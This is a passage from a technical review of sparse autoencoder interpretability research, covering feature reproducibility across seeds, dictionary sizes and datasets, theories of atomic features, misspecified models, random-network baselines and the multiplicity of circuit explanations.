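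On Pythia, the standard TopK dictionaries had an average matched cosine of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 active atoms matched (an overlap of 0.40). With signed codes, about 31 matched. The overlap penalty improved the dictionary by reducing an active atom's total squared overlap with the 79 atoms most likely to be active with it from 0.18 to 0.11, close to the 0.10 expected for random directions. With the penalty, matching pursuit gave more consistent codes, but the SAE's own codes became less consistent.

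The multistep encoder had the lowest error and the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues infer that the encoder is expressive enough, since it fits better than the others and succeeds on synthetic data. They suspect that most of the remaining disagreement arises because optimisation leads different runs to different solutions, but they also mention that the SAEs may be too small for the data.

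The evidence that optimisation causes the disagreement is indirect. Runs would also disagree if the activations allowed many equally good sparse descriptions, and no optimiser could fix that. The theorem doesn't exclude this possibility at the errors in the table, because its guarantee becomes exact only as the error approaches zero. Even the best of these SAEs loses about 15% of an activation's squared length.

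### Forcing agreement

An SAE can also be built to favour a particular answer. Wang and colleagues train ordered SAEs, which must reconstruct each activation from only the first $\ell$ atoms, for every $\ell$:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}p(\ell)\,\Big\|x-\sum_{i\le\ell}z_id_i\Big\|^2.$$

The weights $p(\ell)$ sum to 1. Atom 1 contributes to every term and atom $K$ only to the last, so the most useful features tend to come first. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do this with a few group sizes and don't set the order within each group.

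Wang and colleagues overstate their result when they say that if the true codes are non-negative and the dictionary's spark exceeds twice the number of active atoms, the minimum of this loss recovers the true atoms in order of frequency. The true codes are not optimal when overlapping atoms appear together, and some atoms must overlap in an overcomplete dictionary. Suppose an activation is $d_1+d_2$, the atoms have an overlap of 0.5, and $\ell=1$ and $\ell=2$ have equal weight. With the true atoms, the loss is lowest at amounts of about 1.29 and 0.86 rather than the true amounts of 1 and 1. Raising the first amount slightly above 1 reduces the one-atom reconstruction error in proportion to the change, but increases the full reconstruction error only in proportion to the square of the change.

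The method still helped in a simulation with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions. Compared with standard SAEs, it raised the average cosine with the true atoms from 0.48 to 0.81 and the cosine between runs from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma-2 2B, ordered SAEs kept their atoms in a more consistent order than Matryoshka SAEs, and roughly the first thousand atoms were more stable. Over all 4,096 atoms, however, ordered SAEs were less stable, and they reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

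Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where atoms can lie. Each atom must be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so it stays in the convex hull of the data. Using all the data points would be too expensive, so they summarise the data by 32,000 k-means centres $C$ and write the dictionary, with atoms as rows, as

$$D=WC+\Lambda.$$

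The rows of $W$ hold the weights, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction that lets atoms leave the hull slightly. On DINOv2, this raised the average matched cosine from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, while explained variance hardly changed (89.3% against 89.5%).

Some of this agreement is built in, because the centres stay fixed during training and, in the published code, each atom starts at its own centre. Two runs with the same centres therefore start from the same dictionary, whatever the seed. A convention can make an answer reproducible without making it true, as the choice of rotation does in factor analysis. Other evidence suggests that the constraint does more than make runs agree. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether single latents could detect the individual objects. Accuracy on DINOv2 was 94% for the archetypal SAE and 81% for TopK.

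The drawback is that the dictionary became more crowded, with the largest overlap between two atoms rising from 0.73 to 0.97 and much more of the dictionary's total variation lying along a few directions. Crowding makes it easier to find a similar partner for each atom, which may inflate the agreement score. It also makes codes harder to determine, because an encoder can swap one atom for a near-duplicate with little loss. A dictionary that is more stable by the matched cosine could therefore have less stable codes.

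Gerasimov and colleagues choose stable atoms after training instead. They pool the atoms from several runs, remove near-duplicates, and initialize a new SAE with those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explains almost as much variance as a standard one and contains far fewer unstable atoms. The method requires training several SAEs to obtain one. The further training also makes some atoms less reproducible, which suggests that some unstable directions help reconstruction.

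## Whether features persist across dictionary sizes and datasets

The dictionary size researchers choose seems to affect which features they find. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text, in a small sparse autoencoder (SAE). In a larger one, they found three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters in base64, an example of feature splitting. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported a different change, in which a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

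Splitting can lower the training objective without finding any true feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case in which 1,000 random latents achieve a lower total of error and sparsity penalty than the best two-latent dictionary. As with absorption, a single atom that points along a combination of features can reconstruct that combination with a lower sparsity penalty than separate atoms can. Among 1,000 random directions in a plane, one almost certainly lies very close to any given combination of two features.

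According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, an ideal dictionary trained with this penalty keeps refining as it grows, until every direction in which data points lie has its own atom. Optimisation gets easier in this limit because, with at least $N(N+1)/2$ atoms for $N$ data points, the problem has a convex form in which every local minimum is global. For a million activations, this requires about 500 billion atoms, and the solution is little more than a list of the data.

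### Swapping latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and used two existing SAEs for Gemma-2 2B.

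Their first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction error falls. If the smaller SAE already represents that information, the combined SAE counts it twice and the error rises. Latents usually helped if their cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 on GPT-2, or 0.4 on Gemma. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE were new relative to the smallest, and adding them all reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosines of only about 0.3. In another SAE of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7, so run-to-run differences can't explain much of this, and the smaller SAEs were clearly incomplete.

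Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each coloured shape, and use only one at a time. Sparsity favours the nine latents, although they add no information.

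To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 atoms of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. It had 2,304 latents and used about four per atom. It broke an atom for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with E. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time.

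This is weaker evidence than the stitching result. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough topic match was often enough to pick the right one. A direction can also lie near a sum of other directions without the network treating it as a sum.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and that researchers should try several for each task. Results for the image model CLIP support this conclusion. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), latents best matched human-annotated concepts at a dictionary size of 256 for one type of SAE, 512 for another and 2,048 for TopK.

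However, features do not always keep splitting as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) studies a small network trained on a task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. The number of features measured using SAEs kept growing with dictionary size under a weak sparsity penalty, but levelled off under a stronger one.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting is compatible with a fixed set of true features. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every input $x$, the network's vector is exactly

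$$f(x)=Az(x),$$

where $A$ has $M$ atoms of length one, and the code $z(x)$ has no negative entries and at most $K$ non-zero ones. The atoms must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, $\|Av\|\ge\gamma\|v\|$ for some fixed $\gamma>0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries.

Their first theorem compares $A$ with every other dictionary that represents $f$ exactly and meets the same kind of condition. It assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with amounts that vary too freely to fit inside finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Then:

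- No rival can manage with fewer than $K$ active atoms on every input.
- A rival with the same $M$ and $K$ is the same dictionary, apart from order.
- A rival with fewer than $M$ atoms must use at least $2K$ of them on some input.

The last result goes beyond the older uniqueness theorems, which fix the dictionary's size in advance. To prove it, Peng and colleagues write each true atom as a combination of rival atoms. The span of any $K$ true atoms must lie within the span of some $k$ rival atoms, so those $K$ atoms together use at most $k$ rival atoms. If $k$ is less than $2K$, this bound makes it possible to pair every true atom with a different rival atom, so the rival dictionary has at least $M$ atoms.

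The assumption about amounts excludes the coloured shapes if "blue" and "square" always have the same fixed amounts, because one atom can then replace both. The theorem alone doesn't rule out splitting, because it doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that use $K$ or more atoms per input.

### The recovery principle

In practice $M$ is unknown and probably far larger than any SAE. The second theorem therefore concerns a dictionary of $m<M$ atoms. Number the true atoms from most to least common, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let

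$$T(m)=\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

be the total frequency of the atoms beyond the first $m$. The recovery principle states that the learned dictionary recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i\ge C\,T(m),$$

with a constant $C$ that depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. Recovery means that some learned atom points in nearly the same direction and that its latent fires on nearly the same inputs.

The proof begins with a dictionary that keeps the $m$ most common atoms and drops the rest. This dictionary makes errors only when a dropped atom appears, so its average squared error is at most $K\,T(m)$. A learned dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible must have an error of the same order. If atom $i$ is much more common than $T(m)$, this error can be large on only a small fraction of the inputs that contain it, so the learned dictionary must accurately reconstruct most combinations that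 include atom $i$. For each of these combinations, it needs $K$ learned atoms that span almost the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces isolates atom $i$, provided that every other atom is sometimes absent when $i$ is present.

Suppose the frequencies follow a power law, $p_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha-1)$, and the condition becomes

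$$i\le\left(\frac{\alpha-1}{C}\right)^{1/\alpha}m^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha=2$ and $m=16{,}384$, the theorem guarantees recovery of the $128/\sqrt C$ most common atoms, and quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles that number. The theorem leaves $C$ unspecified, but the value used in the proof exceeds $10^{19}$ even for $K=2$. With that value, the guarantee covers no atoms at this dictionary size. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the bound suggests, and Peng and colleagues don't think the bound is tight. The theorem is more useful as a qualitative prediction that larger SAEs should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

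The theorem applies to a trained SAE only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the SAE's loss is nearly optimal, and the theorem doesn't show that training achieves this. The second is that the learned dictionary satisfies the condition with $\gamma$, which limits the cosine between any two atoms to $1-\gamma^2$, or 0.75 if $\gamma=0.5$. This excludes the endlessly refined dictionaries that the sparsity penalty favours, but ordinary SAE training doesn't impose this limit.

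### Tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a text into a single vector, mainly for search. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million vectors from each model. They counted an atom as persistent if one-to-one matching paired it with a partner at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. The table's last column gives the share of atoms with a partner in an SAE of the same size trained from a different seed.

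| Latents in the SAE | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in another seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-latent SAEs had partners in all five larger dictionaries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger SAE replaces broad features wholesale. The share is lower at 32,768 latents, but the number of persistent Gemini atoms still rises from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the theory predicts. Much of the drop probably has little to do with size, since only 54.5% of atoms match even when the size stays the same.

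Persistent latents also tend to be common. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The theory predicts this too, but rare latents are the least stable across seeds, so the pattern might only mean that SAEs learn common latents better.

The threshold of 0.7 is a weakness because an equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms narrowly matches each of them. A "blue square" atom in a large SAE could therefore count as a match for the "blue" atom in a small one. Comparing firing patterns is a stricter test. If "blue square" fires on a third of the inputs that activate "blue", with similar amounts, the correlation between the two latents is only about 0.58. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7% of the latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE and 66.4%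 in its Nemotron counterpart persisted. This is better evidence that broad features persist, although a latent can still pass after losing nearly half of the inputs it fired on.

They also varied the training data, using 16,384-latent SAEs trained on the full collection, its Wikipedia-based datasets, its other datasets, and two random groups of its datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched across pairs of these collections. At most 15% of principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen to capture the most variance, matched, and typically only about 1% did. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because components with nearly equal variance can rotate almost freely. Some pairs share data, because the full collection contains the other four.

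A second seed on the same data, which is a more demanding comparison, gave 87.0% agreement at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768. Changing the data therefore probably reduces agreement more than changing the seed does. Other evidence suggests that SAEs adapt to their training data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reports that trained SAEs increasingly fail to meet its conditions for an optimal dictionary as the test data become less like the training data.

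An earlier version of the theory, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also predicts that different models share features. In the later experiments, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini SAE matched a Nemotron latent with a correlation of at least 0.7.

### Parent features that vanish and return

The theory also predicts that a large enough SAE will recover both a broad feature and its narrower children. A third theorem extends the recovery principle to families of one parent feature and two children, but covers only when the latents fire, not their directions. Peng and colleagues tested this prediction on word prefixes, cities and species. For each label, such as "starts with a", they chose the latent that best detected it on half the data and scored that latent on the other half. Average scores at every level of the three hierarchies were highest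 in the two largest SAEs.

Some parent features worsened before improving. The table shows how often the latent chosen for "starts with a" fired on three groups of words in the Gemini SAEs.

| Latents in the SAE | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of these words. The largest SAE had both the general latent and the specific ones.

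Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every cat or dog is also a pet. An SAE with only one latent for these atoms learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", which reconstruct every input but leave no latent for pets in general. With three, it can learn the atoms themselves, but each cat or dog then needs two active latents. If the SAE could activate only one latent at a time, it would keep the two mixtures even with a third latent available.

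The number of active atoms matters a great deal. In the main series it rose with dictionary size, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active atoms as well, the parent features no longer vanished. These features may therefore have returned in the main series more because of the extra active atoms than because of the extra latents, and the researchers suggest that too low a limit on active atoms may be the main cause of splitting. But the higher limit also reduced persistence in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE from 72.6% to 58.7%.

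This offers another reading of the GPT-2 results. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained averaged only 35 to 44 active latents at every size, so the largest may have learned combinations because using the parts separately would have required too many active latents. Peng and colleagues make a similar argument about a cluster Templeton and colleagues found for places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. On this view, each latent in the cluster mixes a particular place with a shared San Francisco atom.

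Decomposing atoms can't settle the dispute, because atoms from both large and small dictionaries can be decomposed. Leask and colleagues describe atoms from a large dictionary as combinations of a few thousand simpler ones. Peng and colleagues take an atom from their 4,096-latent Gemini SAE that responds both to mathematical transformations and to the Transformers franchise, and rebuild it from 17 atoms of their largest SAE with a cosine similarity of 0.975. A more direct test would repeat the stitching and meta-SAE experiments on large language-model SAEs with more active atoms. If the atomic theory is right, whether a latent such as "Einstein" separates into parts should not change as the dictionary grows.

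## When a stable latent is still the wrong one

Take measurements that lie evenly between −1 and 1, and use k-means to divide them into two clusters. The boundary between the clusters is halfway between the two centres, at some point $t$. If $t$ is inside the interval, the points to its left average $(t-1)/2$ and the points to its right average $(t+1)/2$, so after one pass the boundary moves to

$$\frac12\left(\frac{t-1}{2}+\frac{t+1}{2}\right)=\frac t2.$$

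Each pass halves the boundary's distance from zero, and the centres converge to −0.5 and 0.5 from every start that gives both clusters some points. No other division scores as well. The squared error per point falls from 1/3 to 1/12, so the clusters account for 75% of the variance. Two researchers with separate large samples would find almost the same boundary. Yet the data contain no groups, and their density does not change at zero.

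The overall shape of the data makes the boundary stable. If points evenly fill a disc, every diameter divides them equally well, so different restarts produce different boundaries. If the disc is stretched into an ellipse, each pass turns the dividing line further until it cuts across the long axis. Nearly all restarts then produce the same boundary, although the ellipse has no more groups than the disc.

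### The nearest wrong model

A model is misspecified if none of its settings gives the true distribution of the data. The guarantees for EM described earlier assume that the model is right. If the data come from some other distribution $P$, the average log-likelihood with unlimited data is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta(x)]=-H(P)-D(P\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(P)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the best fit is the model with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution $P$. Even if this model is unique and an algorithm finds it from every starting point, its latent may not correspond to anything in the process that generated the data.

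For example, suppose we fit the balanced two-group model with variance 1 to data from a single bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.5. Near zero, the EM update is $\lambda'\approx\mathbb{E}[x^2]\lambda=1.5\lambda$, so EM moves away from the merged solution. From every non-zero start it converges to two centres at about ±0.69. The merged solution, which was degenerate when the data had two groups, gives the right number of groups here. EM moves away from it because separating the centres is the only way this model can account for the extra spread. With enough data, a check of the fit would reveal the problem, since the fitted distribution is slightly flatter than a bell curve.

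*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates misspecification from three other failures: estimation error, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between what a method measures and what the researcher claims. The evenly spread data are an example of mismatch. K-means correctly finds the two points that best summarize the data, but it is a mistake to report that summary as two groups.

### Too few active atoms

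SAEs have a similar problem when researchers allow too few active latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) simulated five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and made one of them positively correlated with the other four. An SAE limited to an average of two active latents recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the true dictionary, but with a limit of 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlation was negative, so was the component.

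A short calculation shows why. Suppose an input contains features $f_i$ and $f_j$ in amounts $m_i$ and $m_j$, but the limit allows only latent $i$ to fire. Tilt that latent's atom, and its encoder weights with it, slightly towards the missing feature, from $f_i$ to $f_i+\varepsilon f_j$, rescaled to length one. The squared error on this input changes from $m_j^2$ to

$$\frac{(m_j-\varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2},$$

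which at first falls at a rate of $2m_im_j$. On all other inputs, the tilt costs only an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always pays. The true dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum.

The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments, because it predicts a positive component even for features that rarely occur together, while the simulated SAEs learned negative components too. The difference is probably due to the SAE's constant offset, which the proof leaves out. An offset can account for the missing feature's average contribution, and the sign of the component then depends on the correlation.

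In a larger simulation with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with a limit of five active latents. Every latent mixed features, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the true dictionary. Too high a limit also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct. Raising the limit from 2 to 11 during training left many latents wrong, while lowering it from 20 to 11 gave the correct features.

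Restarts are unlikely to expose this error. The mixing follows the correlations in the data, so independent runs should learn similar mixtures, although the study didn't match latents across runs to confirm this. Choosing the most reproducible setting could make the mixing worse. Song and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia agreed best at the lowest number of active latents tested, and a low limit causes this kind of mixing.

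Atoms that share a stray component overlap, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average overlap between atoms as a warning sign. In the simulations, this overlap was lowest when the number of active latents matched the true number of active features. In SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, which was also roughly where the latents worked best for detecting labelled concepts. Most public SAEs in their survey use fewer than 100 active latents. On one Gemma layer the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out limits on active latents that are too low than at finding the right one.

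### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. Interpretability researchers can run the same kind of control by applying their method to a network with random weights.

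Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with randomised weights. A larger language model described each sampled latent from examples of where it fired, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and random networks. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

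The control suggests an explanation. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so its activations carry information about which words are in the text. One latent from a randomised network fired on the word "small" and another on "tasks". Such latents are real features of the text and can be described accurately, but they don't show anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues did separate trained networks from randomised ones with a simple measure of how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, while latents from randomised networks mostly kept responding to one word or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one by comparing repeated runs.

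Other results limit how far the finding generalises. Bricken and colleagues had found that description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and random versions of the smaller Pythia models also scored lower than the trained ones. A forum comment in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* reports that interpretability researchers consider the results valid but think they partly reflect the scoring pipeline. Heap and colleagues say only that high average scores don't show that an SAE has found learned computation. They add that SAEs may still capture such computation in trained models.

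### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. One baseline fixed the atoms at random directions and trained only the encoder and offsets. A second trained the atoms too, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. A third fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the atoms. The table shows results for SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active on average, on a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B.

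| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative latent, where guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing tests whether replacing some latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. Description scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and about 0.88 for one with atoms near their random starting values.

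The strongest baseline is not fully random and can learn a good deal about the features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any random atom. But an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can also have a cosine of up to 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas the best of 73,728 random atoms would typically reach only about 0.09. The stricter baselines did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing, although they still trained half of the SAE without constraint.

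The abstract's statement that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is also too strong. Across two language models and three seeds per setting, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on concept detection in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30, though many of the gaps are small. If random atoms reach 0.69 in concept detection, a score of 0.72 is weak evidence that the trained atoms are the network's features. In such a large dictionary, some latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

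Some of the measures are unreliable even without such baselines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined the most widely used set of SAE tests. He checked how much scores varied when he repeated a test on the same SAE, whether they tracked the truth in synthetic cases, and whether they distinguished different stages of training. Two metrics failed more than one of these checks, and he recommends against using them to evaluate SAEs.

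### Many explanations of one small network

Some researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a subset of its neurons and connections that produces the behaviour on its own. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one such explanation passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit.

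One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, it found an average of 535.8 ways to read the neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. These explanations can involve different intermediate steps. For example, one might describe a circuit as computing "either input, but not both", and another as computing "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

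Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry out their intermediate steps. They replaced the activity of the chosen neurons with their activity on a different input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. In all, 159 assignments of neurons to steps passed this causal test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

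As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a test on it can't rule out many explanations. A richer task might leave fewer, but a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its narrow final layers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds evidence of the same problem in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a circuit study would report, in language models from three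 families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can produce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the size of a network that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference in output doesn't change that answer.

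*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether circuits obtained through different, equally defensible analysis choices are just different descriptions of the same computation, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Whether circuits built from SAE latents are equally ambiguous is still an open question, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

A circuit can also be reproducible without being informative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of a task, but removing one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks but inconsistent across examples.

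### Useful without being unique

A latent doesn't have to be unique or real to be useful. If someone can store only one bit about each of the evenly spread measurements, the k-means split at zero is the best choice. Méloux and colleagues point out that several valid explanations may be harmless if the goal is to predict or control behaviour. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how one research team moved to judging interpretability work by testable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models.

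This position is sound as long as researchers check each use separately. Generating hypotheses requires the least checking, because a later experiment can reject a bad idea, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands for this reason. A monitor needs to be tested on labelled examples that were not used to choose the latent, preferably from the setting where it will run, because two latents that agree on familiar text may disagree on new text. It should also beat simpler methods. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two studies in which SAEs did worse than supervised baselines.

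A latent that works for one purpose may not work for another. One that mixes "dog" with a little of "cat" may detect dogs well enough, but adding its direction to a model's activations would push the model towards both concepts. If the latent also contains a negative amount of some unrelated concept, adding it may produce activations that never occur in normal use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results from steering models with SAE latents. Evaluating an intervention therefore requires measuring its side effects as well as its intended effect.

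### Which check tests what

Whether a procedure has settled is the easiest of the four questions to test, usually by running it longer. The table shows which of the other three each common check addresses.

| Check | Question it tests | How a wrong latent can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | Best value; uniqueness | All runs make the same mistake |
| Other sizes and data | Uniqueness; partly reality | The same bias affects every version |
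| Planted features | Best value; whether the best answer is the true one, for synthetic data | Real data differ from the synthetic data |
| Random baselines | Reality | The baseline is too weak, or the latent reflects only the text |
| Interventions | Reality | The effect is real but not specific |

If restarts end with different scores, some have missed the best value, and if they reach the same score with different latents, the latent isn't unique. On the evenly spread data, restarts reach the same score with the same latent.

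Changing the data exposes that artefact. If the sample covers −1 to 2 instead, the boundary moves from 0 to 0.5, whereas a real gap between two groups would stay where it was. Changing the number of clusters is a less clear test. With three clusters the boundaries are at ±1/3 instead of 0, but with four there is a boundary at 0 again.

Testing a method on planted features gives only indirect evidence about the latents it finds in real data. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and widely varying frequencies. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. On Gemma, however, TopK SAEs with random parts were competitive with fully trained ones, so success on synthetic data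 didn't carry over to an advantage on real activations.

A random baseline shows what score a method would get if there were nothing to find. K-means with two clusters accounts for 75% of the variance in evenly spread numbers, so the same score on real data does not by itself show that the data has two clusters. For networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons with several randomised versions. Twenty are enough for a significance test at the usual 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. The paper also suggests randomising only some layers, which can show whether a feature depends on what those layers have learned.

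Intervening on a latent is the most direct way to test whether the network uses it, but passing the test is little evidence that the explanation is unique, since many of the XOR explanations passed a causal test perfectly. An intervention that changes nothing doesn't show that the latent is unused either, because a second pathway may produce the same behaviour when the one the network normally uses is removed. Intervening on several components together can reveal such backups, and measuring the effect on unrelated tasks shows whether the damage is specific to the behaviour.
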